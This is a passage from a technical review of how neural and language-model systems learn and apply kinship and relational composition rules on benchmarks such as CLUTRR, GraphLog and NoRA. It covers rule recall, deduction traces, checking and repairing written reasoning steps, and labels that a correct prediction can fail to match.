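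With two conditions, neither keeping the two best proofs nor keeping one proof of each type was enough on its own. The two best proofs can both be direct matches, one with each condition. Keeping one proof of each type guarantees a place for a rule, but the model's three candidate rules still compete for it.

More data did help the combined method. Recall for two-condition rules about properties rose from 0.16 with 50 entities to 0.64 with 100, 0.90 with 200 and 0.98 with 800. De Jong and Sha write that the model can learn from as few as 11 facts that follow from the rule, but that was in the 50-entity dataset, where recall was 0.16.

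The remedy had other limits. For rules with three conditions, recall reached only 0.64 even with the three best proofs of each type. When the generator planted two rules instead of one, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.63 for rules with one condition and from 0.92 to 0.47 for rules with two. GraphLog's worlds and CLUTRR have far more rules, so these results don't show that the method would recover a whole benchmark's rules. The method tolerated some noise, with recall still at 0.90 for one condition and 0.82 for two when the planted rule held in 80% of cases instead of all of them. At 70%, recall fell to 0.44 and 0.34.

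### A block that stores its rules in a table

Mohsenvand's layer has no soft matches when it works on CLUTRR's graphs. The layer is a block of operations that the network repeats in rounds. For each ordered pair of people, the block keeps one bit for each of 20 relations. A bit is on if the story states the relation or the block has derived it, and it never turns off. The story of Brett, Frank, Boyd and Jim has 12 ordered pairs, so 240 bits. Three are on at the start: "father" for Brett and Frank, "brother" for Frank and Boyd, and "father" for Boyd and Jim.

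A separate table records which two relations give which third. It has an entry for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible composition rules, and each entry is either on or off. In every round, the block goes through all pairs of people and all possible people in the middle, and applies every rule that fits:

1. In the first round, father ← (father, brother) turns on "father" for Brett and Boyd. At the same time, uncle ← (brother, father) turns on "uncle" for Frank and Jim.
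2. In the second round, grandfather ← (father, father) turns on "grandfather" for Brett and Jim, which is the answer. The fact that Frank is Jim's uncle leads nowhere but does no harm.

A small final step with 40 trainable parameters reads the answer from the bits of the queried pair. This block tries every order of merging relations at once, whereas R5 has to choose which two to merge and can get stuck. If the table contains the right rules and the block runs for enough rounds, it cannot miss an answer because of the merging order.

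Mohsenvand trained the table on stories with two relations, using a single round, and then froze it. During training, each possible rule has a weight and is on if that weight is above one half. In three runs on each of CLUTRR's two training sets, the resulting table contained exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. With the training set that has stories of up to four relations, the block was right on all 826 test stories of five to ten relations. The best system in an earlier published comparison scored 98% on stories of ten relations. The block's only errors were on the nine short stories with two derivable answers.

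The benchmark paper counts 16 gender-neutral rules, while McGill University's *Introducing CLUTRR* mentions 15. The table has more than 60 entries, which supports the count of 16, because 15 rules with at most four gendered versions each would give at most 60.

### The role of short examples

In a two-relation story, a single round can only merge the two stated relations to derive a relation for the queried pair. The training answer is then the head of the rule. There is only one possible proof, so training cannot settle on a wrong one that happened to start with a higher score. Mohsenvand used such examples, whereas De Jong and Sha kept alternative proofs in training.

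Exact recovery is also less surprising because Sinha and colleagues included every combination of two relations in the training data. A program that recorded the relations and answer in each two-relation story would collect the same rules without a neural network. The result shows that gradient training can produce an error-free table and that the block can reuse it on much longer stories. It doesn't show that the block would find the rules if it had to infer them from longer stories. R5 had to solve that harder problem in the GraphLog world without two-relation samples, where its recall was 0.70.

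*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) found a similar effect of short examples in transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to apply several functions in succession. A transformer trained only on examples with four functions failed to learn the task, but one trained on an even mixture of examples with one, two and four functions learned to apply four correctly. The short examples therefore helped without a schedule that put them first.

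### The effect of surplus rules

Mohsenvand arrived at this training procedure after four earlier versions, and reports how many surplus rules each version learned (rules beyond CLUTRR's 62). The accuracy figures cover all test stories, and the ranges cover runs from different starting weights:

| Version | Relations in training stories | Surplus rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to 4 | 7,938 | 6.7% |
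| Second | 2 to 4 | 58–72 | 97.5–98.8% |
| Second | 2 to 3 | 65–73 | 78.1–80.8% |
| Third | 2 to 4 | 89–111 | 46.6–62.9% |
| Third | 2 to 3 | 10–15 | 95.5–98.7% |
| Fourth | 2 to 4 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Fourth | 2 to 3 | 0 | 99.2–99.4% |

The first version activated all 8,000 possible rules, so its rule recall was 100% but its precision was 0.8%. Its answers were little better than picking one of the 20 relations at random. The second version also had 100% recall, with about 50% precision. Judged by rule recall alone, both would look as good as the final version.

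The number of surplus rules does not determine how much they lower accuracy. The second version had about the same number with both training sets, but its accuracy differed by almost 20 points between them. The two training sets come with different test stories, which may explain part of the gap. Which rules are surplus also matters, because a false rule has no effect unless its body occurs.

Suppose the table contains the false rule uncle ← (father, uncle). In the story about Brett and Jim, the block would turn on both "uncle" and "grandfather" for the two men, and the final step would have to select one. R5 could store the same false rule and still answer correctly if it merged "father" and "brother" first, because it would then never use the rule. Trying every order lets the block avoid dead ends, but it also makes the block apply every false rule whose body appears.

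False rules have more chances to apply in longer stories. If we count only pairs in chain order, a story with three relations has three pairs whose relation is not stated, and a story with ten has 45. A false bit for any of these pairs stays on and can trigger further rules. A table with surplus rules can therefore work well on short stories and fail on long ones.

Errors in the input can also produce extra rules. When Mohsenvand's block learned from relations that a language model extracted from the stories, instead of from the stories' graphs, its tables had 74 to 81 rules, and only three of the six tables contained all 62 true ones. The language model had misread about one in nine of the stated relations and had also added relations between people where the story gave none.

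### Starting weights in recent models

All six runs of Mohsenvand's final version produced the same table, so the starting weights did not affect which rules it learned. The starting weights did matter when the same kind of block was trained on the less direct task of identifying ancestors. All 15 runs learned this task when the language model supplied the direction of each statement (which of the two people is the parent), but only five of ten did when the block had to learn the directions from the answers. Those ten runs also used a smaller language model, but it made no errors reading names and wordings in the tests, so the failures more likely came from having to learn the directions. The five successful runs answered every test question correctly. As in the 2019 experiments, runs that differed only in their random start could end in complete success or in failure.

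*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports similar differences between runs of a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The model had to learn a parity rule, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. On the harder version, only one of three runs learned the rule, even with the largest setting reported for that case. On an easier version, all the runs made the transition at nearly the same point in training. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a rule that is close to the limit of what a model can learn.

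### Selecting a design on the test stories

Mohsenvand scored all four earlier versions on the test stories before settling on the final one. Researchers normally use validation stories for such decisions, but these were no longer than the training stories, and the failures did not appear on them. For example, the third version fixed most of the problem with one training set but made results with the other much worse, and this was visible only on the long test stories.

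The final version's accuracy is therefore not an independent estimate of how well the method works on new problems. Before the experiments, Mohsenvand estimated a 55% chance that every run would learn exactly the 62 rules. The paper counts this forecast as correct because the final version did so, although the first three versions did not.

The match between the tables is less vulnerable to this kind of selection than the accuracy, because the final version learned its table from training stories alone and the comparison with the benchmark's list requires an exact match. But someone with only short stories and no list of rules would have had little reason to prefer the final version to the second version, which also did well on short stories. De Jong and Sha avoided a fixed test set by generating new data for each experiment. A comparable test for Mohsenvand's block would be to run the training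 procedure, without further changes, on GraphLog's 57 worlds.

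## What does a step-by-step deduction trace show?

A deduction trace records which rules led from the given facts to the prediction for a single query, and in what order, whereas a list of extracted rules shows what a model could apply. Researchers can compare each step with the ground-truth rules to find right answers that rest on wrong rules. R5's traces record the computation that produced the answer, but a language model writes its steps as text and may have reached the answer in another way.

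### R5's traces on CLUTRR

Lu and colleagues print three traces from CLUTRR. As in the benchmark's own labels, each relation in them names what the second person is to the first. In the shortest trace, Jason's wife is Ruth, Ruth's daughter is Stephanie, and Stephanie's aunt is Evelyn. The query is what Evelyn is to Jason, and R5 answers it in two steps:

1. daughter ← (wife, daughter). Jason's wife's daughter is his daughter, so Stephanie is Jason's daughter.
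2. sister ← (daughter, aunt). His daughter's aunt is his sister, so Evelyn is Jason's sister.

"Sister" is the target relation, and both rules are on CLUTRR's list, but neither rule holds in every family. The first can fail because Stephanie could be Jason's stepdaughter. The second can fail because Evelyn may be Ruth's sister, which would make her Jason's sister-in-law. The trace follows the benchmark's conventions exactly, but someone who knew only the facts of the story could not be sure of the answer.

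The second trace is about what Cristina is to Jeff. R5 reduces a path of five relations in four steps:

| Rule applied | Path afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | sister, mother, husband, daughter, aunt |
| mother ← (sister, mother) | mother, husband, daughter, aunt |
| sister ← (daughter, aunt) | mother, husband, sister |
| sister ← (husband, sister) | mother, sister |
| aunt ← (mother, sister) | aunt |

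The answer matches the target relation, but the third rule isn't on CLUTRR's list. A husband's sister is a sister-in-law, and CLUTRR has no rule that derives that relation. The listed rules can still derive "aunt" in a different order. Merging "husband" and "daughter" into "daughter" first leaves the path (sister, mother, daughter, aunt), which three listed rules reduce to "aunt".

R5 probably learned the extra rule from a longer training path. Suppose a story has the path (husband, daughter, aunt) and the target "sister". The listed rules solve this by merging the first two relations. If R5 instead merges the last two into "sister", it is left with the pair (husband, sister) and must give that pair the head "sister" to match the target. The new rule is wrong about families but gives the benchmark's answer whenever R5 merges in that order.

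The third trace, which reduces seven relations to "son-in-law", also uses a rule missing from CLUTRR's list, that a granddaughter's aunt is a daughter. Two of the 12 steps in the three traces therefore don't match listed rules, although all three answers are right. Lu and colleagues mark the ground-truth rules only in their GraphLog traces, so a reader has to compare the CLUTRR steps with the list by hand.

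### An invented relation in a GraphLog trace

GraphLog's relations have no everyday meaning, so the benchmark's list of rules is the only standard for judging a step. A program looks up the step's body in the list and finds a rule with the same head, a rule with a different head, or no rule for that body.

One of the two successful GraphLog traces that Lu and colleagues print has seven steps and ends with the target relation, r_6:

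1. r_2 ← (r_3, r_13)
2. r_1 ← (r_2, r_20)
3. r_3 ← (r_1, r_20)
4. unknown_44 ← (r_3, r_9)
5. r_6 ← (r_3, r_3)
6. r_9 ← (r_3, r_6)
7. r_6 ← (r_9, unknown_44)

The first three steps reduce the relations r_3, r_13, r_20 and r_20 to a single r_3. In step 4, R5 merges r_3 and r_9 into unknown_44, an invented relation whose meaning it never identified. Steps 5 and 6 reduce three r_3 relations to r_9. The last step combines this r_9 with unknown_44.

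Steps 4 and 7 cannot match the ground-truth list as written, because unknown_44 does not occur in the benchmark. Replacing it in step 7 with its body from step 4 gives a rule with three relations in the body:

r_6 ← (r_9, r_3, r_9)

We can check whether this rule follows logically from the ground-truth rules by using them to merge r_9, r_3 and r_9 in both possible orders. If either order ends in r_6, the rule follows, and the invented relation was unnecessary. If neither does, R5 learned a regularity that isn't in the ground truth, perhaps from wrongly labelled training samples. Lu and colleagues present the rule as an example of R5 learning long rules but don't report such a test.

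### What a few traces cannot establish

The two successful GraphLog traces have three rules in common, so they probably come from the same world. Together they use eight different rules in which every relation has a name. A GraphLog world has 20 ground-truth rules, so even if all eight are correct, at least 12 are missing from the traces. Measuring rule recall therefore requires checking the whole memory.

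A handful of traces is also too few to estimate how often R5 gets the right answer with a wrong rule. If a researcher drew five traces at random and found no bad step, the share of flawed traces could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lu and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, so the examples are weaker evidence than a random sample. Lu and colleagues also print two traces that end in a relation other than the target.

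A complete check would be simple for R5. A program could save the trace for each of the 1,000 test queries in a GraphLog world and calculate the share of correct answers whose steps are all on the ground-truth list. Lu and colleagues report accuracy and rule recall, but not this share.

### Traces that are the computation

R5 can merge two relations only by looking up a rule in its memory, so its trace is a log of what it did. In the story of Jason and Evelyn, both orders of merging need the rule sister ← (daughter, aunt). Without that rule, R5 could not reach "sister" from this path. This link between the trace and the answer follows from R5's design, so it doesn't need to be established by experiment.

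The log shows how the answer follows from the facts. It doesn't record why R5's agent merged one pair before another, so it doesn't show how R5 found a path to the answer.

Mohsenvand's attention layer, which in each round applies every rule that fits, would also allow traces of this kind on CLUTRR's graphs. A program could record the round in which each derived relation appeared and work backwards from the answer. The record would contain many derived relations that were not used to reach the answer.

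### Traces that a language model writes

A language model can also list steps that look like R5's, but its steps are text, and no rule memory forces the answer to follow from them. The model's answer may be determined before it writes the steps, or it may write a correct chain and then give an answer that doesn't follow.

Current language models can often solve kinship problems without writing any steps. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models 500 generated family graphs and asked only for the relation. For example, if Julia is Ben's sister and Ben is Eric's father, the answer is that Julia is Eric's aunt. Qwen3.8-Max answered 98.4% of the problems correctly and Gemma 4 31B answered 98.2%. When such a model writes out its steps, they may describe a valid derivation that did not produce the answer.

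Written steps mattered more when the problems used unfamiliar words. Pashby replaced the family terms with nonsense words and defined each one, for example stating that "wug" means that two people are siblings. On these problems, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was 86.2% without written steps and 99.8% when it could use up to 512 tokens (pieces of words) to reason before answering. Qwen3.8-Max gained less, from 93.0% to 95.4%. The written text can therefore help a model reach an answer, but how much it helps depends on the model and the wording of the problem.

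### Asking a model which rules it used

*When No Paths Lead to Rome* tests whether language models can name the rules behind their own answers. Its benchmark, NoRA, has 284 rules about families, schools, workplaces and homes. Many of its queries need off-path facts, which lie on no path between the two queried people.

OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini received the complete numbered list of rules, two worked examples, and a story with a query. They had to return the relation, the numbers of the rules needed to derive it, and an explanation. This rule recovery task only requires the models to select the right rules from a list, not to discover them.

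One worked example shows what a full answer requires. In the story, with names in place of numbers, Maya is Tess's maternal aunt, and the question is what Tess is to Maya. From this, three rules establish that Tess is Maya's niece or nephew. To choose between the two, the model has to use the facts that Omar is Tess's parent and has no sons. A fourth rule uses these facts to establish that Tess is female, and a fifth establishes that she is Maya's niece. A model could easily answer "niece" but omit the rule that uses the facts about Omar.

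Most of the rules o3 listed were relevant, so its precision was good, but it left out many rules the derivation needed. Its recall was especially poor on queries with many off-path facts. The paper shows these results in a chart and gives no exact figures in its text.

The answers followed a similar pattern. In stories without ambiguous facts, o3 was almost always right when a query needed no off-path facts. Its accuracy fell sharply when a query needed three, and it solved none of those that took seven inference steps. The results for o4-mini were slightly worse.

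Unfamiliar rules are an unlikely explanation. In a separate test, the researchers showed o4-mini the body of each NoRA rule and asked it to supply the head, or to judge whether the facts could all be true together. It was right for 96.1% of the 284 rules. Evidently, a model can answer correctly about a rule on its own and still fail to identify where a long derivation requires it.

A rule can also be missing from the model's list because the model took a shorter route. NoRA has no rule that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, so a solver has to derive this through a shared parent, which takes at least four steps. The paper found that o3 instead used the familiar rule directly. Every query with a reasoning depth of more than nine steps that o3 solved contained this subproblem, so these queries were easier for o3 than the benchmark's step count suggests.

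The paper treats a right answer with an incomplete list of rules as a sign that the model may have taken a shortcut. That suspicion is reasonable, but there are other explanations. The model may have used an obvious rule without listing it, such as the one that turns "maternal aunt" into "aunt". A query may also have several valid derivations, and a score based on one of them would penalise a model that followed another. Even a complete list would not prove that the model had used those rules, because it could work out a suitable derivation after finding the answer.

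*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a related result from MIRAGE, a 2025 study in which language models had to infer a rule from examples. The models often predicted new cases correctly but failed to state the general rule. *Beyond Prediction* adds that such failures are hard to interpret if the examples fit more than one rule. NoRA's task avoids this problem because it gives the models all the rules.

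### Checking and repairing written steps

Instead of asking a model which rules it used, a researcher can check each step it wrote. *Reason Popper-ly* (July 2026) does this on CLUTRR and also repairs the steps that fail. The system needs a table of composition rules, which it builds before the test:

1. A language model solves training stories and labels each written step as stated in the story or inferred from two earlier steps.
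2. A program turns every inferred step into a triple of two relations and their result. Triples from solutions with the right final answer count as positive examples, and those from solutions with a wrong answer count as negative ones.
3. Popper, a program that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples, finds a set of composition rules that fits the triples.
4. The researchers check these rules against a table derived from CLUTRR and add any that are missing.

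Because of the last step, the finished table is not evidence that rules can be recovered from a model's written reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many of the rules Popper found and how many came from the benchmark. The experiments therefore measure how much a correct table helps a language model. As with R5's scores, the labels in the second step are noisy because one wrong step turns all the correct steps in the same solution into negative examples.

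During the test, the language model writes a complete solution. The program then looks up the two premises of each inferred step in the table. If the table's result differs from the model's, the step is a violation. If the table has no entry for the pair, the program leaves the step alone.

Suppose a model writes that Brett is the father of Frank and Frank is the brother of Boyd, so Brett is the uncle of Boyd. The table gives "father" for this pair, so the program replaces "uncle" with "father" and deletes all later steps, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the program finds no more violations, and the model then gives its final answer.

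The researchers drew 3,073 CLUTRR stories and set aside 200 with two relations for learning the rules. They tested three ways of answering. In the first, the model reasoned without help. In the second, it only extracted the facts, and a program composed them with the table. In the third, the program repaired the model's own steps. For stories with eight to ten relations, the accuracies were:

| Model | Without help | Program composes | Repaired steps |
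|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.4% | 42.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 19.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 75.1% |

Repair improved on unaided reasoning for every model at every story length. The second method, in which a program composed extracted facts, did about as well as repair for most models on stories with two or three relations. On the longest stories, repair had the higher average for all five models, but the 4.6-point difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was smaller than the variation between test runs.

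GPT-5.4 still got about a quarter of the longest stories wrong after repair. Checking a trace against the table shows only whether each conclusion follows from its premises, so a trace that misstates a fact from the story can pass every check and still end in a wrong answer. Steps that the table doesn't cover can also be wrong.

#### Types of error

The program sorts violations into four types. The model may combine the right premises but draw the wrong conclusion, fail to reverse a relation before using it, state the conclusion in the wrong direction, or cite a premise that the story doesn't support. For example, the model has to reverse a relation when the story says "Mildred is the daughter of Gerald" but the chain runs from Gerald to Mildred. It should then use "father", and using "daughter" leads to a wrong result.

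In the three small models, wrong conclusions were the most common type of error, at 43–49% of the detected errors. They made up only 16% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where forgotten reversals accounted for 75% and 78%. Unsupported premises accounted for at most 2% in any model. The stronger models thus seem to apply the composition rules well and to fail mostly at keeping track of the direction of each relation.

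Earlier models had more trouble with the rules themselves. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's solutions by hand and found that wrong rules caused 65% of its errors on CLUTRR. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues classified wrong answers and *Reason Popper-ly* classifies wrong steps.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that some pairs of relations have more than one correct result. For example, a grandmother's daughter can be a person's mother or aunt. A program that checks steps against a table with one result per pair could therefore mark a step as wrong even though it is true in the family described.

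#### Right answers from invalid steps

Step-by-step checks can also measure how often a right answer follows an invalid trace. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models this way in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, using 1,200 problems about the order of events. The problems use 13 relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". A solver works out what follows from the stated relations, and a program compares every step a model writes with the result.

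Mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid steps about 28% of the time, while some small models gave a wrong answer after valid steps. Scoring only the answers would count the mid-sized models' invalid reasoning as success and miss the small models' valid reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a statement is true given all the facts of the problem, so a true statement can pass even if it doesn't follow from the steps before it. *Reason Popper-ly* tests the inference itself by looking it up in a rule table, but this works only for pairs of relations in the table.

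Both methods need steps that a program can read. *VeryTrace* (2026) extends the idea to more general reasoning by translating written text into four types of step (assumption, calculation, deduction and conclusion). Each deduction has to fit a pattern from a fixed library. One pattern is an unstructured fallback for deductions that fit no other, and those deductions get a looser check.

### Testing whether the steps affect the answer

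A valid trace shows that the answer can be derived from the facts. To find out whether the model's answer depends on the trace, a researcher can edit it and see whether the answer changes.

In *Reason Popper-ly*, correcting the models' written steps raised accuracy, which is evidence that their answers depend on those steps. The paper cautions that a model may settle on an answer before it writes the trace, in which case the repairs would have little influence. Part of the gain may also come from copying, because a fully repaired trace often ends with the relation that the query asks for. The results show that models use corrected text when they have it, but not how they reached their original answers.

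Zhu and colleagues tested how rules in the prompt affect GPT-4's accuracy. They had GPT-4 solve training problems and state a rule at each step, then kept the rules that occurred often enough and usually led to right answers. On CLUTRR problems in symbolic form, GPT-4 was right 50.6% of the time with five worked examples. Adding the collected rules to the prompt raised its accuracy to 64.3%, but when the conclusions of these rules were replaced with random ones, accuracy fell to 9.9%.

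GPT-4 therefore relied heavily on the rules in its prompt, including false ones. The experiment doesn't show whether it relies as much on rules it writes itself. A direct test would replace one correct step in a model's own trace with a false one, let the model continue, and count how often the final answer changes to the relation that follows from the false step. The corresponding test for R5 would edit one entry in the rule memory, and the effect on any given sequence of merges can be calculated in advance.

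## How can a correct prediction fail to match the label?

A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the target relation, the one answer the benchmark records for the query. A model can therefore lose points for a prediction that follows from the benchmark's own rules. Lu and colleagues found two such predictions when they checked R5's GraphLog traces against the ground-truth rules.

### R5's two mismatches

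One query has the path (r_16, r_20, r_13) and the target r_13. R5 reduces the path in two steps:

1. r_6 ← (r_20, r_13)
2. r_3 ← (r_16, r_6)

Both rules are in the ground truth, so r_3 is a correct conclusion. Lu and colleagues found no way to derive r_13 from the ground-truth rules, and R5's own rules don't lead to it either. Someone who knew all the rules could have given the same answer, and the test program would have marked it wrong.

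The other query has the path (r_8, r_15, r_8, r_4) and the target r_5. R5 again uses only ground-truth rules:

| Rule applied | Path afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | r_8, r_15, r_8, r_4 |
| r_19 ← (r_15, r_8) | r_8, r_19, r_4 |
| r_17 ← (r_19, r_4) | r_8, r_17 |
| r_18 ← (r_8, r_17) | r_18 |

No ground-truth rule in this world has r_5 as its head, so the rules can't produce the target from any path. But R5 had learned an extra rule from the training samples, r_5 ← (r_8, r_18), which does lead to the target if R5 merges in a different order:

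| Rule applied | Path afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | r_8, r_15, r_8, r_4 |
| r_10 ← (r_8, r_4) | r_8, r_15, r_10 |
| r_18 ← (r_15, r_10) | r_8, r_18 |
| r_5 ← (r_8, r_18) (extra rule) | r_5 |

R5's memory thus supported both r_18 and r_5. If R5 had predicted r_5, the test program would have marked that answer correct, even though it depends on a rule outside the ground truth.

Lu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the entities might help a model choose between the two relations. GraphLog describes its entities only by their relations to one another, so this knowledge would have to come from the surrounding edges. R5 does not use edges that are not on a path between the two queried entities.

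### Merging order within the ground truth

The two derivations of the r_5 query merge the last three relations, (r_15, r_8, r_4), in different orders. Merging from the left gives r_19 and then r_17, while merging from the right gives r_10 and then r_18. All four rules are in the ground truth, so the ground truth gives two results for one path, even though no two of its rules share a body.

The same happens with subtraction, where (9 − 5) − 2 is 2 but 9 − (5 − 2) is 6. Each subtraction has a unique result, but the final answer depends on which one is done first.

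The four relations in the full path can be merged in five orders. One gives r_18, as in R5's trace. Another leads to the pair (r_8, r_18), for which Lu and colleagues name no ground-truth rule. The other three require a rule for (r_8, r_15) or (r_8, r_19), and the printed examples include no rule for either pair. The ground-truth rules may therefore yield other relations for this query.

A program can find all of them without trying every merging order separately. It first records what each pair of neighbouring relations produces, then moves on to stretches of three relations, four relations and so on. It splits each stretch in two at every possible place and combines every relation recorded for the left part with every relation recorded for the right part. For (r_15, r_8, r_4), it would record both r_17 and r_18. A path of ten relations has 4,862 merging orders but only 165 such splits.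 The query's derivable set consists of the results from every path that joins the two entities.

### Stories with two answers in CLUTRR

When CLUTRR's rules support two relations as the answer, Mohsenvand's attention layer derives both. After training on the graphs of stories with two to four relations, it matched the label on 1,039 of 1,048 test stories. The other nine stories all have two derivable answers and are among the 222 test stories with at most four relations.

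The rules that Sinha and colleagues print for CLUTRR show how this can happen. Suppose a story gives a man's wife, her son and the son's grandfather, and asks what the grandfather is to the man:

- **Merging from the left:** The wife's son is the man's son, and his son's grandfather is his father. The answer is "father".
- **Merging from the right:** The son's grandfather is the wife's father, and the wife's father is the man's father-in-law. The answer is "father-in-law".

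In a real family, either could be true, because a child has two grandfathers. The two orders apply CLUTRR's rule about a child's grandparent to different parents. Among paths of three relations, the printed rules conflict only for this pattern of spouse, child and grandparent, so this pattern probably causes many of the nine conflicts.

The layer's errors give only a minimum for the number of such stories in the test set. When the layer derives two relations, its final step has to choose one, and if it happens to choose the target, the story counts as correct despite the conflict.

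One published correction to CLUTRR may involve the same conflict. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) used a language model to extract facts from the stories and a logic program to answer the questions. It reports 16 errors in the data, including a story labeled "mother" that should have been labeled "mother-in-law". CLUTRR's rules can derive both labels from a path such as (husband, son, grandmother). If this story has such a path, its label follows from the benchmark's rules even though it is wrong about the family.

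The other 15 errors concern the input:

- Five stories have an inconsistent relation graph. In one, a man's daughter has an aunt who is also the man's spouse, so she should be the daughter's mother.
- Nine stories have a correct graph, but a sentence stating a supporting fact names the wrong person.
- One story expresses the fact that two people are brothers by calling them someone's grandsons, although two grandsons can be cousins.

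The last two kinds affect only models that read the text, not those that receive the graph. A model that reads the text can reason correctly from what the story states and still fail to match the label.

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming* found doubtful cases, and a manual check in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) also found several CLUTRR stories with more than one possible answer. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) set aside questions that depend on four doubtful compositions involving step-relatives or in-laws. For the remaining 2,307 questions, the answer derived from the rules matched the label in all but one case. A stricter selection also left out siblings inferred through a shared parent, because they could be half-siblings. The derived answer matched the label for all 330 questions in that selection.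 CLUTRR's labels are therefore very reliable where ordinary kinship leaves no doubt about the answer, and a researcher can check a model on those questions separately.

### Sorting mismatches by cause

With the derivable set for each query, a researcher can separate a model's errors from problems with the benchmark:

| Model's output | Target is derivable | Target is not derivable |
|---|---|---|
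| Derivable relation other than the target | The rules support several relations | The label is wrong or the rule list is incomplete |
| Relation that is not derivable | The model is wrong according to the rules | Neither answer has support from the rules |
| No answer | The model lacks a rule or merged in an unsuitable order | The rules can't produce the target either |

The nine CLUTRR stories belong in the upper left cell because CLUTRR is constructed so that the target can always be derived. R5's two GraphLog mismatches belong in the upper right cell.

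Deciding between a wrong label and an incomplete rule list is harder. As Sinha and colleagues describe its construction, GraphLog's world graph should not contain targets that cannot be derived from the rules. The graph is built by adding rule bodies alongside existing edges, so undoing these additions in reverse order would always lead back to the original label. If no rule had r_5 as its head, an edge labelled r_5 could have no alternative path beside it.

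The released data must therefore differ from this description, or the rule list that Lu and colleagues used must lack rules that helped build the graph. The mismatch may come from how inverse relations are handled. GraphLog's rule generator pairs some relations with inverses, and if the program that builds the graph also adds reversed edges, it can create paths that no composition rule produced. Neither paper tests this explanation. A researcher could test it by having the generator record which rule created each edge, then examining the record of a query whose target the rules cannot derive.

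### Is the extra rule an error?

R5's extra rule, r_5 ← (r_8, r_18), lowers rule precision because it isn't on the ground-truth list. But R5 learned it from training samples, and the rule produces the recorded answer for at least one test query.

However, a correct prediction on the test set is weak evidence that the rule describes a general regularity, because the training and test graphs come from the same world graph. Suppose this graph contains an r_5 edge from a to d, and also a path from a to d made of an r_8 edge and an r_18 edge. The generator may then have added longer routes alongside the r_18 edge:

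1. It uses r_18 ← (r_15, r_10), so (r_8, r_15, r_10) also leads from a to d.
2. It uses r_10 ← (r_8, r_4), so (r_8, r_15, r_8, r_4) leads from a to d as well.

All three paths have the target r_5 because they join the same two entities. The sampler assigns sequences of relations, rather than pairs of entities, to the training and test sets, so it could put (r_8, r_18) in the training set and (r_8, r_15, r_8, r_4) in the test set. R5 would then learn the extra rule from a and d and be tested on the same two entities. The rule would predict the test label even if it held nowhere else in the world graph.

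A researcher could first count how many pairs of entities in the world graph have a path (r_8, r_18), and how many of those pairs also have an r_5 edge. If only one pair has such a path, R5 may have learned a coincidence. The researcher could then use GraphLog's generator to build new world graphs from the same 20 rules. If pairs with the path still tended to have an r_5 edge, the learned rule would be a real regularity of the generator, though not one of its 20 rules; otherwise, it would describe only the original graph.

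On CLUTRR, R5 learns an extra rule that a husband's sister is one's own sister. This rule also produces right labels, though it is not on the list. It should still count as an error when rule lists are compared, because it can give a wrong answer when the husband's sister does not first appear as a daughter's aunt.

### Scoring against every relation that holds

*When No Paths Lead to Rome* avoids the problem of a single target by recording a set of relations for each query in its benchmark, NoRA. If Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, she is also his aunt, so the answer contains both relations. Two people can also be both brothers and schoolmates.

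NoRA includes ambiguous facts, such as that Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul. A solver considers each possible situation, rejects those that break a constraint, and keeps only the relations that hold in all the remaining ones. Formally, the answer for entities x and y is

R = ⋂ {rels(x, y, A) | A is an answer set of the story},

where an answer set A contains all the facts of one possible situation, and rels(x, y, A) contains the relations from x to y in it.

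In one example, Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. He is a colleague of Mary, whose child John lives in Rome and has a schoolmate. NoRA's rules imply that John is underage, that he lives in the same place as his mother, and that colleagues live in the same place. Bob must therefore live in Rome, because a constraint forbids anyone from living in two places. Who Eve's parent is cannot be determined from the story, so the correct answer to a query about Eve and Ann is the empty set.

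The main experiments use exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if it contains the whole set and nothing else. A model that predicts "aunt" but leaves out "maternal aunt" gets no credit. The Edge Transformer is a network that represents every pair of entities. On test cases as difficult as the training cases, it reached 88.5% when the input showed only one relation per pair and 90.0% when the input could show several.

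Training also has to allow for several right answers. NBFNet, a graph neural network, got no test cases right when trained with a margin loss, which is poorly suited to queries with several right relations. It got 57.6% of the same cases right when trained with a loss that scores each relation separately.

R5 gives only one relation per query, so exact match would mark it wrong whenever two relations hold. A better measure for R5 would count a prediction as correct if it is in the derivable set. Both of R5's GraphLog mismatches would then count as correct. But this measure becomes easier to satisfy as the set grows. If the set contains four of 16 possible relations, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. Researchers who use this measure should also report the average size of the derivable sets.

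Accepting every derivable relation is also too lenient when two relations exclude each other. In the CLUTRR example, it would accept both "father" and "father-in-law", although the man in question can't normally be both. A constraint can express this exclusion. In NoRA, a story whose facts and rules break a constraint in every possible situation has no answer set, and the generator discards it. Adding suitable constraints to CLUTRR's generator would keep such conflicting stories out of the benchmark.

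For existing benchmarks, the simplest remedy is to report the usual accuracy and, separately, how many predictions can be derived but don't match the label. The usual accuracy allows comparison with earlier work, such as the plain accuracies that Khalid and Schockaert report on GraphLog. The separate figure shows how much of a model's apparent error might come from the labels.

### Counting failures to answer

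Plain accuracy also counts a query as wrong when R5 gives no answer. Lu and colleagues call the share of unanswered queries the invalid prediction ratio.

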